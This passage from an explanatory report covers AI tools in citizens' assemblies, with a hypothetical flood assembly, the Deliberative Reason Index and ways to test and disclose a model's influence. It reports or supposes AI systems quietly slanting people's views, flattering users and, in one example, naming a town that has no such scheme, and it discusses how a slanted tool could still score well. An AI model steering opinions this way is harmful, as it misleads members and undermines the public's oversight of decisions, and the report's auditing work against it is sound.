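The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed. In the 303 groups with people on both sides, the effect compared with the video was 0.38. In the 88 groups without opposing views, it was 0.04, though with so few groups the true effect could be much larger or even negative. Practice in considering objections probably helps more when someone in the group will raise them, so the flood assembly should seat supporters of different options together. Members of one-sided groups also became more extreme during the discussion in all three conditions.

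The index also has a limitation that matters a great deal here. It scores how well people justify a position, but not whether the reasons are their own. A member who repeats a model's argument fluently could score higher than one who struggles to explain her own. (A different measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, compares people's agreement on considerations with their agreement on options.)

### When people changed their minds

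People who used the reflector changed their opinions earlier than the others. The table shows the average size of the change on a seven-point scale:

| Condition | During reflection or video | From start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| AI reflector | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Writing alone | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The discussion still moved people who had used the reflector by 0.55 points, compared with 0.70 for the video group. (The stages can add up to more than the total because some people moved back.) Li and colleagues suggest that the reflector gave people some of the benefits of a group discussion in advance. They take the similar totals as a sign that it did not systematically steer anyone.

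The totals are weak evidence for this because they measure how far people moved, not in which direction. The average direction also did not differ between conditions, which is more reassuring. But the experiment covered three policies and one model, and an average can hide pushes in opposite directions. Participants mostly rated the reflector as neutral, but most people who used the biased writing assistant rated that as neutral too.

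The timing is a concern even if the totals are the same. When a member changes her mind during a discussion, others can challenge what persuaded her. With a reflector, she changes it in private, and all 40 members are talking to the same model. If the model leans slightly towards the wall, they could arrive at the discussion already agreeing, each believing that she reached her view by herself. There might then be nobody left to challenge the slant, as with a slanted option card.

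A question can also contain an argument. One participant supported the Medicaid work requirement because people who receive help should contribute to society, and later remarked that health is the source of wealth. The reflector generated a question about how his principle fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy before they can work. He called the problem "somewhat circular", and by the end of the experiment his support had dropped from 5 to 4. Li and colleagues present this as a success. Although the question built on his remark, the connection to his principle came from the model and is a familiar objection to the policy. A different question, about what people gain from volunteering, might have increased his support instead.

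### Models that argue back

Some AI systems are meant to argue with their users. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 153 people to predict whether applicants would get into graduate school. One group worked alone. A second group made a prediction, saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation, and then made a final decision. A third group estimated how much each factor, such as grades or references, should count, then saw the AI's estimates and argued with it about the biggest differences. Either side could revise its position.

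People who argued with the AI were right 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for those who saw a recommendation. They also followed the AI less often when it was wrong (47 per cent against 65 per cent). Twenty-one of the 48 people who argued with the AI said the discussion helped them spot its limitations, and some noticed that it was penalising applicants for their nationality. But Ma and colleagues do not report that they were significantly more accurate than people working alone, and those working alone were more satisfied.

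The researchers chose hard cases on which people and the AI tended to disagree, so the results may not apply to easier ones. Each participant also decided alone, and admissions have a known outcome, whereas nobody can look up the right answer about flooding. Still, people in both AI groups had committed to their own view before seeing the AI's, and those who then received a recommendation relied on it too much. Writing first is therefore not enough if the model then recommends an answer. Comparing one consideration at a time makes it easier for people to reject the unsound parts.

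A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group seems to prefer. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI devil's advocate with 48 people in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. After about every eight messages, the model posted a message questioning the emerging consensus. Juniors and seniors were more satisfied with the process and the outcome than in a discussion without AI, but juniors did not feel significantly safer speaking up.

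Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, compared this approach with one that sounds kinder. The junior could send her objection privately to the model, which rephrased it and posted it as its own, mixed in with arguments it had made up. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had proposed this design in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, hoping it would protect people who were afraid to disagree. The study involved 96 people in 24 groups, so only 12 juniors tried each version. They rated their experience on a seven-point scale:

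| Juniors' ratings | No AI | Model makes its own objections | Model also passes on the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

These two experiments probably shouldn't count as separate evidence for devil's advocates. Juniors' average psychological safety when the model raised its own objections is 4.08 in both papers, with the same standard deviation, so the larger study appears to include the earlier groups.

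### When counterarguments help a minority

The model's own objections showed that disagreement was acceptable, and juniors didn't have to defend them. One junior said she no longer felt like the only person who stood out. The seniors could also ignore the model's objections without ignoring her.

When the AI relayed the junior member's view, the seniors dismissed it. They did not know that some of the AI's messages came from her, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." She could not say the argument was hers without giving up her anonymity. She also had to follow the discussion while briefing the AI, then wait up to eight messages for it to speak. Some juniors also disliked how the AI reworded their views.

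Neither version gave juniors much power, since final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time. The participants were playing assigned roles in a Korean online experiment, and a tenant facing her actual landlord might value anonymity much more. Lee and colleagues accept that passing on messages could still be worthwhile where open dissent risks severe punishment.

No member of the flood assembly formally outranks another, but a tenant may find it hard to contradict three homeowners at her table. The model could ask the table, "Who would have to leave under this plan without being paid?" This gives her an opening to raise her concern without the model pretending to speak for her. If she wants to raise it anonymously, a facilitator could read her exact words from an unsigned card and say that they came from a member. The facilitator would read the card to all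 40 members, because everyone at a table of five would guess who wrote it.

A bad counterargument can also burden a minority. If the model makes a weak case for the storm drains, the eight members who support them have to repair it before they can make their own. They should be able to correct or withdraw any objection the model makes on their behalf. Lee and colleagues also suggest requiring groups to respond to objections before closing a decision. For the assembly, a short written answer would be enough, even if it is "we have no answer to this".

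### A weighing session for the flood assembly

These findings suggest the following order for a session:

1. Members write down by hand which considerations matter most to them and which option they prefer, if any.
2. Each member spends a few minutes with a model that asks about what she has written, under rules like the reflector's.
3. She revises her page herself.
4. Members discuss the options at mixed tables, without the model.
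5. The model then gives one short objection to each of the five options and to doing nothing. The tables answer all six.

Naaman also turns to AI in his own work only after writing down his thoughts. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote alone became slightly more extreme than those who watched the video. That difference disappeared after the group discussion, so members shouldn't vote until they have talked as a group.

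The reflector asks questions before it raises objections because questions give the model less room to argue for an option. In this respect it resembles ExtendAI, the investment assistant that commented on people's own plans. The model should raise objections to every option, at the same length and in a different order at each table, because challenging only the leading option would favor the others. Each objection should contain one claim that members can check against the cards, since a long list might persuade them by its length alone.

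The model should not draft anyone's personal statement, because doing so could change the writer's own views as well as how others perceive them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes the way readers see writers and their opinions. A polished paragraph could make an unsure member sound certain, and her neighbours would respond to a position she does not hold. Members who find writing difficult can dictate to a person or to transcription software, and those who need a translation can have one. Organisers should turn off writing suggestions on any laptops they provide, since many word processors now include them.

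In the second step, suppose a retired bus driver has written, "I want the wall. My mother is 84 and a move would kill her." The model asks what the wall would have to do to keep his mother safe where she is. He replies that it would have to keep the water out of her house. The model asks whether he knows how the water got in last time. He doesn't, and asks if it came up through the drains. The model says it can't tell him, but that the hydrologist has been mapping this and will be in the room after lunch. It then asks how someone who prefers relocation might think about his mother. He answers, "They'd say she'd be stuck upstairs with no power."

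The model could easily have asked, "Since the wall won't stop water from the drains, wouldn't your mother be safer in a new home?" Every fact in that question might be correct, but it gives him the conclusion. Even the milder question about how the water got in could weaken his support for the wall. To treat both sides fairly, the model has to ask supporters of the storm drains the same question, because new drains won't help a house that floods from the river.

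He crosses out his first line and writes: "I want the wall if Mum's street floods from the river. If it's the drains, I want the pump. Either way, she needs a way out when the power goes."

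## Testing whether the tool distorted the justification

The retired bus driver's revised page suggests that he weighed his reasons, but the organisers need to know what happened to all 40 members. Suppose that after the weighing session 36 of them call the model helpful, discussion at the tables stayed friendly, and 31 members favour the wall. A very good session could produce these results, but so could a pleasant model that nudged people towards the wall.

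### Why satisfaction, agreement and good manners prove little

People's opinion of a tool is a poor guide to its effect on them, as the biased writing assistant showed. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), people discussed policy with one of six models. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, such as how accurate and enjoyable it was, but the six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views.

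Agreement can come from shared reasons, but also from tiredness, deference or a slanted description that everyone has read. It is hard to distinguish reasoned agreement from submission to the majority (Flechtner, 2025, *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*). Counting changes of opinion doesn't help either, because opinions also change when like-minded people push one another towards extremes (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023, *How Deliberation Happens*).

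A high score on the Discourse Quality Index is not enough either. *The Deliberative Deficit* cites research on human groups whose discussions were respectful and well run but did not improve their reasoning.

### Shared understanding without agreement

A better test would look at how members' reasons relate to their choices. It should not require them to agree, because people with different values can reasonably want different things. Political theorists use the term meta-consensus for a shared understanding of what matters in a dispute, whether or not people agree on the answer. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe three forms. In the flood assembly they might look like this:

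- Normative: a member who cares most about cost accepts that keeping neighbours together is a legitimate aim.
- Epistemic: members accept that "the water came up through the drains" is a credible claim, even if some doubt that it explains most of the flooding.
- Preference: members agree on which options deserve consideration.

*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) pairs this idea with inter-subjective rationality, which means that any two members should agree on how to rank the options about as much as they agree on the considerations. A tool that changes members' choices without changing their reasons breaks this pattern.

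### How the Deliberative Reason Index works

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how closely a group fits the pattern. Each member privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, such as "No scheme should send more water downstream", and then ranks the options. An analyst compares every pair of members twice, once on the statements and once on the options:

DRI = 1 − (2/nₚ) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

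| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | Two different members |
| Cᵢ | Member i's ratings of the considerations |
| Pᵢ | Member i's ranking of the options (her preferences) |
| ρ | Spearman correlation: 1 if two people put things in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders |
| Vertical bars | The size of the gap between the two correlations, ignoring its sign |
| Σ | Add up the gaps for all pairs |
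| nₚ | The number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n members, or 780 for 40 |

Suppose the bus driver ranks the options in the order wall, drains, park, fields, relocation. A shopkeeper swaps the wall and the park but otherwise agrees. Two options have each moved two places, so the squared differences sum to 4 + 4 = 8. With five options, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.

The next table adds a tenant and compares the three members' rankings at the start with their rankings after two possible versions of the session. Their views on the considerations stay the same throughout.

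| Pair | Considerations | Preferences at the start | After good deliberation | After a slanted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and shopkeeper | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Driver and tenant | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Shopkeeper and tenant | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Sum of the gaps | – | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| DRI | – | 0.33 | 0.80 | −0.60 |

At the start the gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 1.0, or 0.33. Good deliberation raises it to 0.80, although the three members agree less about the options than before. The tenant has realised that her priorities and the shopkeeper's lead to different choices. The slanted tool gets all three to rank the options identically. This would look like a success in a satisfaction survey or a vote, but the DRI falls to −0.60 because the members still disagree about the considerations.

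*The Deliberative Deficit* gives the range of this formula as −1 to 1. The upper limit is right, but scores can fall below −1. Two people who agree completely on the considerations but rank the options in opposite orders have a gap of 2, which gives a DRI of −3. Large groups cannot get near −3, because 40 people cannot all hold opposite rankings to one another. Niemeyer and colleagues describe the same measure geometrically, plotting each pair of people as a point with agreement on considerations on one axis and agreement on preferences on the other. They then measure the point's distance from the line where the two are equal. That distance is the gap divided by √2, so a smaller average gap always means a smaller average distance. They report that random answers score close to 0 and that most real groups score between 0 and 1.

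### What the index has shown in real forums

A 12-person citizens' jury in Far North Queensland had to decide what to do with a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed a good deal about the considerations but much less about the options. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this gap on misleading claims from both environmental and development campaigners, which had split people into camps. The jury's DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

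Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied, and that taking part raised it by 0.113 on average. In a Swedish study, the two groups that deliberated improved, while a control group that only filled in the surveys did not. This is good evidence that the index responds to deliberation, though the analysis covers only 387 of the 722 participants, and those who completed both surveys may have been more engaged than the rest.

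The index also depends heavily on its survey. Flechtner warns that if the survey leaves out a consideration that matters to some participants, their choices can diverge for no visible reason. Without a statement about drains, for example, flood assembly members who support the pump would seem inconsistent. Researchers usually collect statements from interviews and the media, which is laborious. For a Swiss assembly on health costs, Flechtner had a language model draft them from news articles. That could save weeks, but it is risky when the survey is meant to test a model, because the same consideration might be missing from both the discussion and the survey. The flood assembly should take its statements from members' handwritten pages and residents' letters.

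The free software package *deliberr* can do the arithmetic. Its manual (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) describes a test that shuffles the data, 10,000 times by default, to check whether the link between considerations and preferences could be due to chance. The package now uses an adjusted formula unless the user asks for the original. Analysts should choose a formula before they see any results, and use the same survey throughout, because scores from different surveys are not strictly comparable.

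### How a slanted tool can get a high score

The slanted tool in the example scored badly because it changed only the members' rankings. Suppose it also persuades all three members that moving would destroy the community and that nothing matters more. Their views on the considerations now match perfectly, as do their rankings, so every gap is zero and the DRI is 1, the best possible score.

Niemeyer and colleagues concede that the index would rise if people conformed on both considerations and preferences, or if they unconsciously adopted an expert's view of the issue. They think both are unlikely. People fill in the surveys privately, so they gain nothing socially by conforming, and in the Swedish study even pairs who still disagreed moved closer to the line. An expert's framing would have to be comprehensive and very persuasive to win over people with varied perspectives. They add that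 there is nothing wrong with participants accepting such a framing after reflection.

These replies work better for a hydrologist, whom another expert can contradict in front of everyone, than for a model that talks to each member alone. Private surveys remove the pressure to please the neighbours, but they do not protect members from persuasion. The index can therefore help detect choices that don't match members' reasons, but other checks are needed to determine whether the tool supplied both the choices and the reasons.

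### Checks that catch a joint shift

Members' handwritten pages record the reasons they had before using the model. An auditor can compare these pages with the reasons the assembly finally gives. Any new reasons should be investigated, though they are not a fault in themselves, since people deliberate partly to find them. If 25 members cite the cost of rehousing pets, which none of them mentioned before, the auditor should find out where they got the idea.

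A comparison group shows what would have happened without the tool. Organisers assign people by lot either to talk to the model or to answer similar questions on paper. Both groups need the same cards, experts and amount of time. Otherwise, a difference between them might come from ten extra minutes of thought. If only the group with the model starts to care more about neighbours and prefer the wall, the tool is the likely cause, even if both groups have a high DRI.

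Organisers can also randomly vary the wording of the model's questions, using "leaving the district" in one version and "moving to higher ground" in the other. Both phrases describe the same plan, so if support for relocation depends on which one people saw, the wording influenced their views. This test can't detect a slant that both versions share, such as never mentioning the households downstream, so organisers still need the group without the tool.

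### Tracing where recommendations came from

Transcripts can help show where a recommendation came from. For *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara recorded 19 MIT students during a three-day assembly on campus sustainability. The students drafted 29 recommendations and passed 16, each with at least 80 per cent approval. A language model extracted 488 spoken suggestions from more than 40 hours of audio.

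The researchers used embeddings to find the 100 suggestions furthest in meaning from any final recommendation, then reviewed them by hand. Fifty-four were concrete proposals, and 13 of those were distinct, workable ideas that the recommendations had missed. Most of the others overlapped with a recommendation or expressed priorities, so a gap between what people say and what they recommend is often healthy.

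They also profiled each delegate by collecting every passage in which that person revealed a view on a given proposal. One delegate voted for a draft that called on MIT to sell its fossil-fuel investments, then moved to neutral on the last day, when experts raised doubts about feasibility. On the first day, the same delegate had worried that selling abruptly would take money from climate research and lower-income students. The experts may have strengthened that doubt, but someone who saw only the votes would probably think they had changed the delegate's mind.

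The flood assembly could use this method to look for the tool's influence, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not use it for that. It would keep everything the model wrote, find where each reason in the final justification first appeared, and note whether that was in a member's page, an expert's testimony, a table discussion or a chat with the model. Appearing first does not prove influence, because two people can think of the same thing independently. A person should check the passages the software finds, and members must agree to the recording. Some tenants may speak less freely with a microphone on. If so, the assembly would do better to rely on written pages and the model's logs.

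### Comparing a model's influence with a deliberative poll

A comparison group can show that a model changed people's views, but not whether the change was an improvement. Hewitt and colleagues suggest comparing the change with the results of a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. In such a poll, a random sample of people answer questions about policy, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. Then they answer the same questions again. If a model moves people's views in the same direction as the poll does, its influence is less worrying.

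The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as voting reform, energy, taxes and the behaviour of chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 people to talk with one of the six models about either travel or a set of these proposals. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had them said their views had changed.

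Average shifts in opinion after these conversations tended to match those in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). Conversations about travel showed no such association, so merely using a chatbot does not explain the result.

Unlike the polls, the conversations with models did not make people less divided. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations left it about the same. The spread of individual opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, though that rise was not significantly different from the change in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that models tell people what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, but did not test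 this.

The researchers give several reasons for caution. A model may shift people's views in the same direction as the poll did, but in a quite different way. Polls have their own biases, since someone has to choose the briefing material. They also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. All the participants were American. A model might give better information than the poll did and score worse for it, so people should investigate large differences case by case. The researchers also advise developers not to train models to score well on the comparison.

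Nobody has held a deliberative poll on flooding in this district, so the flood assembly can't apply the benchmark directly. It can use the same idea by comparing people who talk to the model with residents who discuss the same cards with each other. A discussion group would take more organising than a group working on paper, but it would better show how ordinary discussion affects people's views.

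### Why a simulated assembly is not a substitute

*The Deliberative Deficit*, which Flechtner published in August 2026, gives good reasons not to run the test on AI agents instead of residents, even though recruiting residents takes time and money and agents could finish overnight. It reports results from 1,980 runs with five agents each, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 model configurations. The runs used a simulator that *Can LLMs deliberate?* calls DelibSim. In a third of the runs, the agents took the survey twice without any discussion, and in the rest they discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys.

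| Measure | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Change in DRI | +0.029 | +0.099 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

(The change in DRI is for agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. Diversity is the average distance between two participants' survey answers.)

The agents' discussions scored about as well as people's on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index. Their reasoning improved much less than people's, and the small gain was not reliable across topics. It was largest, about 0.24, on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and negative on Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala. The agents also began with about a third of the diversity of human groups, and mixing models from different companies raised their diversity only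 to about 9.5.

The low diversity makes the DRI result harder to interpret. Agents that give nearly the same answers from the start will have small gaps and a high index, which leaves little room for improvement. But the high index doesn't make them a better stand-in for an assembly, because they have few differences to reason about.

Flechtner then gave agents the views of real participants in a pilot with 60 deliberations. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, above the human level, but the DRI did not improve. Agreement on options had risen more than agreement on considerations in human groups, whereas only agreement on considerations rose among the agents. Each agent had instructions to adopt its assigned viewpoint consistently, which may have kept some from changing their rankings. The pilot also covered only three topics and two models. All the models in the main study date from 2025 or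 earlier, so newer ones may do better.

For now, a rise in DRI among simulated residents would not show that a tool is safe for real ones. These agents could still help find crude faults before the test, such as a chatbot that recommends the wall whenever someone asks it to.

### A test plan for the flood assembly

The organisers therefore test the model on people, in two stages. The first is a rehearsal a month before the weighing session, with 300 adults from elsewhere in the city. They all read the option cards and rate each option from 1 to 7. The organisers then divide them by lot into three groups of 100. One group answers the reflection questions on paper, another talks to the model, and the third talks to a version of the model that uses different but equivalent wording. Everyone then rates the options again.

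The second stage takes place in the assembly. Twenty members, chosen by lot, reflect with the model, and the other 20 reflect on paper. All 40 complete the DRI survey before reflecting, right after it, and after the table discussions. The middle survey gives the cleanest comparison, because once members start talking, those who used the model can influence those who did not.

| Measure | When | What stops the use of the model |
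|---|---|---|
| Average change in support for each option, model against paper | Rehearsal | A difference of 0.3 points or more for any option, if it appears again in a repeat |
| The same change, one wording against the other | Rehearsal | The same |
| Change in DRI, model against paper | First to second survey in the assembly | The model group does worse by 0.1 or more |
| Origin of each reason in the draft justification | Before the final vote | Two or more reasons that came from the model and that no member can defend in her own words |

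Any such reason has to come out of the draft. If the model fails either test in the assembly, the organisers turn it off and members repeat the private step on paper before they vote.

These thresholds are judgements. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, noted that research had not produced threshold values for high and low deliberative quality. The organisers chose 0.1 for the DRI because taking part in a forum usually adds about that much, so a tool that lowers the group's DRI by 0.1 may cancel the benefit of meeting. They write all the thresholds down before the rehearsal, and someone who had no part in choosing the model applies them.

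If individual changes have a standard deviation of about one point, a tool that really adds half a point of support will cross the 0.3 threshold in about 92 per cent of rehearsals. For each comparison, there is also about a 3 per cent chance that a harmless tool will cross it. With five options and two comparisons for each, perhaps a quarter of harmless tools would raise at least one false alarm, so the plan includes a repeat.

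The assembly itself is too small for such precision. With 20 members in each group, a comparison of average ratings would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The DRI uses 190 pairs from each group, but they are not independent because every member appears in 19 of them, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance. The organisers accept the risk of a false alarm because members would lose only a chatbot, whereas an undetected slant could lead to families losing their homes.

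In the rehearsal, support for the wall rises by 0.4 points more among people who talked to the model than among those who worked on paper. The auditor reads the conversations and finds that supporters of relocation usually got a question about the neighbours they would lose, but supporters of the wall rarely got one about the 60 households downstream. The organisers rewrite the model's instructions to include questions about the people each option would harm. They repeat the test with 200 new volunteers, and the difference falls to 0.1 points.

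## Disclosing the model's part and keeping it open to challenge

After the rehearsal, the organisers rewrote the instructions that tell the model what to ask. The flood assembly's members will talk to this model, and their conclusions may contribute to families near the river losing their homes. Both the members and the families should be able to find out what the model did and object to it.

### What to disclose, to whom and when

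A line such as "AI helped to prepare this report" gives readers nothing to check. Weinberg argues that participants should be able to see how a tool categorised and weighted their contributions, and that organisers should document their method and offer a way to complain. The flood assembly could keep this record:

| What the record contains | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version, supplier and dates of use | Everyone | In the invitation, and after any change |
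| Full instructions, with earlier versions and reasons for changes | Everyone | Before members use the model |
| Documents the model worked from, without residents' names | Everyone | With each summary or card |
| Test results, including the failed rehearsal | Everyone | Before the weighing session |
| Options it suggested and texts it reworded, before and after | Everyone | Before the final vote, or earlier if a member asks |
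| Each member's conversation with the model | That member, and the auditor if she agrees | Straight away |

The dates matter because, as Weinberg points out, a supplier can change how its system behaves without asking anyone.

Most members will learn more from the instructions than from any technical description, because anyone can notice that a list of questions mentions neighbours but leaves out the 60 households downstream. A technical description can't fully explain a particular output, since even the experts who build these models cannot fully trace how one produces it, according to the OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*.

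Disclosure has limits. Chwalisz and colleagues quote Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop a reflection tool for Japanese assemblies: "Transparency addresses intentional bias; it doesn't solve emergent framing effects." The organisers had not meant to favour the wall, and they found the slant by testing the model rather than by publishing its instructions.

### What a label does to an option

Some members could dismiss an option labelled "suggested by AI", as senior participants in one of the devil's-advocate experiments ignored objections because an AI had posted them. Others could defer to it, since many people assume AI output is impartial and accept it unchecked, which researchers call automation bias. A label also does not protect anyone from a slanted suggestion, as the failed warnings about biased writing assistants showed. But if the organisers hide the model's part, members cannot consent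 to it, and those who find out later will have good reason to distrust the rest of the process.

The best evidence on how people react to AI in deliberation concerns whole processes, not single options. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas to match the population on age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks drawn at random from a list of 12, such as choosing topics, summarising contributions and translating. In three of the descriptions a human did the task, and in the other three AI did. After each description, people rated their interest in taking part and answered five questions about the quality of the process, including whether they trusted it.

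Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people were less interested when AI did the task and expected the deliberation to be worse. They call this the AI penalty. It was small on average, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for expected quality. It appeared mainly among people who saw serious risks or few benefits in AI. Those who saw large benefits, or who thought an AI could have a personality or a sense of humour, showed little or no penalty. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

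People particularly disliked AI summarising content, organising arguments and combining opinions, although researchers tend to consider these its most promising uses. People accepted AI fact-checking about as readily as human fact-checking.

These results matter most for the invitation letter. If the letter mentions AI, some of the people most suspicious of the model may decline, and the assembly will lose the members most likely to question the model's output. Organisers already balance age, gender and background when they select members, so they could ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and balance those too. They can also promise that nobody will have to use the model.

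The participants were imagining an event, and experience might change their minds. Each description also gave the task entirely to a person or entirely to AI, so the study doesn't show how people would feel about a summary that a model drafts and a facilitator corrects.

### Judging options before learning their source

A reasonable compromise is to disclose the model's part in three stages:

1. Before anyone agrees to take part, the organisers explain what the model will do and that the list of options will not show who suggested each one until later.
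2. Members compare and shortlist the options without source labels. This applies to every source, because members might also dismiss an idea from a neighbour they dislike.
3. Before the final vote, members receive the full record and have time to discuss it.

The second stage should hide who suggested an option, because a pump works equally well whoever thought of it. It should still show who supplied the facts about the option. If a card claims that the pump would keep a street dry, members need to know whether the claim came from the hydrologist or from a model.

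Delaying the labels withholds information from members, but they agreed to the delay, and any of them can ask for the record sooner. In the flood assembly, the labels are only partly hidden. Everyone knows that the council wants a wall, and members read the model's suggestions as a separate batch, so some will remember which ones they were. Another assembly could type up the model's suggestions in the same format as members' cards and shuffle them together. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results give organisers a reason to try this sequence, but they don't show that it works.

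The record for the shortlist might look like this:

| Option | Who thought of it | The model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Flood wall | Council | None |
| Relocation, with rented homes first | Council, model and two tenants | Suggested the rented homes when speaking for tenants |
| Raised houses with a park | A member | None |
| Upstream fields with flood doors | Model and members | Suggested paying farmers and named three towns, one of which has no such scheme |
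| Storm drains and a pump | Four households | Reduced the idea to "local infrastructure" in a summary, which volunteers corrected |

The model also drafted all five cards, so the record includes its drafts next to the final versions.

Members rank the options privately just before they see this table and again after discussing it. If the upstream fields lose support, the members who changed their minds can explain why. Others can weigh a reason like "one of the three towns doesn't do this", but not the bare fact that the idea came from a machine.

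### Whether the losing side accepts the result

Whichever option wins, some members and many residents will have wanted another. Political scientists use the term losers' consent for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they don't get their way. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi et al., 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent by connecting decisions to participants' experiences.

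In their experiment, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. A model picked out the relevant passages from each interview and predicted how strongly that person would support each proposal.

The researchers also showed about half of the 181 a display that arranged the interviewees by predicted support. Viewers could listen to recordings of interviewees, starting with one each from the low end, middle and high end of the scale. Interviewees who saw the display could correct the model's prediction about themselves. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

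Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34, which could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.06). The display did not detectably change what people thought of the proposals. So the losing side trusted and understood the decision more, but the evidence that they would abide by it is weaker.

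For people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees had invested more in the process and took losing harder. Members of a citizens' assembly give up several weekends, so 0.18 may be a better guide to how they would react. The comparison groups saw only the result, so a good explanation written by a person might have worked just as well.

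To make everyone lose, the researchers had to stage the results, choosing which interviewees to display so that average support matched the planned outcome. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages "were not real" but was reassured by hearing a recording from their own interview. Staging is normal in experiments, but here it shows that a well-designed display can increase trust in a false result. Organisers should therefore make sure that people can check a decision, as well as asking whether they trust it.

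Another participant complained that majority support was no reason for a decision, because it didn't show whether the policy would be good for business. The flood assembly should publish its vote count with its reasons and its answer to the strongest objection. It could add short recordings of residents on both sides, if those residents consent.

### Rights of challenge

People also need a way to act on what they find in the record. Since 2022, the Dutch government has run a public Algorithm Register, which the OECD's *What can governments do?* recommends as an example. It lists algorithms the government uses and explains how to object to a decision based on one. Before the register existed, 26,000 families in the Netherlands had been wrongly accused of childcare-benefit fraud because of a skewed algorithm.

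For the flood assembly, the rules might be:

| Challenge | Who can make it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a dropped option | Two members before the shortlist vote, seven afterwards | The option returns to the list or joins the shortlist |
| Correct a summary | Anyone whose words it covers | The facilitator corrects the line or prints the objection beside it |
| See the instructions | Anyone, including the public | The organisers provide the full text within a day |
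| Run the task on another model | Any three members | The facilitator uses the same material and publishes both results |
| Proceed without AI | Any member for herself, or a majority for the whole assembly | People do the work, or the assembly drops the task |

Seven members can restore an option after the shortlist vote because seven first choices would have won it a place.

Models from different companies often give similar answers, so a second model is more useful for finding something new than for confirming the first one's answers. Anything it adds should go to the members as a suggestion.

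The right to proceed without AI is easy to honour in the weighing session, where members can reflect on paper. Anyone who wants to opt out should do so before the organisers draw lots for the test, or sceptics will be overrepresented in the paper group and bias the comparison. The right is harder to honour when discussions are recorded, because if one person at a table refuses automatic transcription, the facilitator has to switch it off for the whole table and take notes.

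Somebody also has to settle disputes. Three assembly members drawn by lot could do this after the auditor has established the facts from the logs. The council, the supplier and the facilitators should not make the final decision, because the council has a favourite option, the supplier wants its product to look good, and the facilitators may be defending their own work. The three members would give written reasons before the next vote, and any seven members could appeal to the full assembly. A majority should not be able to overrule a resident about what she meant in her own letter.

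Suppose a member reads the record and finds that the facilitator asked the model for options that would keep the school open and make repairs affordable, but never for options that would serve the first objective, "nobody drowns". She and two others ask for the missing request to be put to another company's model. That model suggests a warning system, with a list of neighbours who will help people leave. The facilitator argues that it is too late to add options. The panel rules that the warning system would work alongside all five existing options, so members can vote on it separately. The retired bus driver, whose mother would need a way out when the power goes, seconds the proposal.

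### Which uses are common and which are rare

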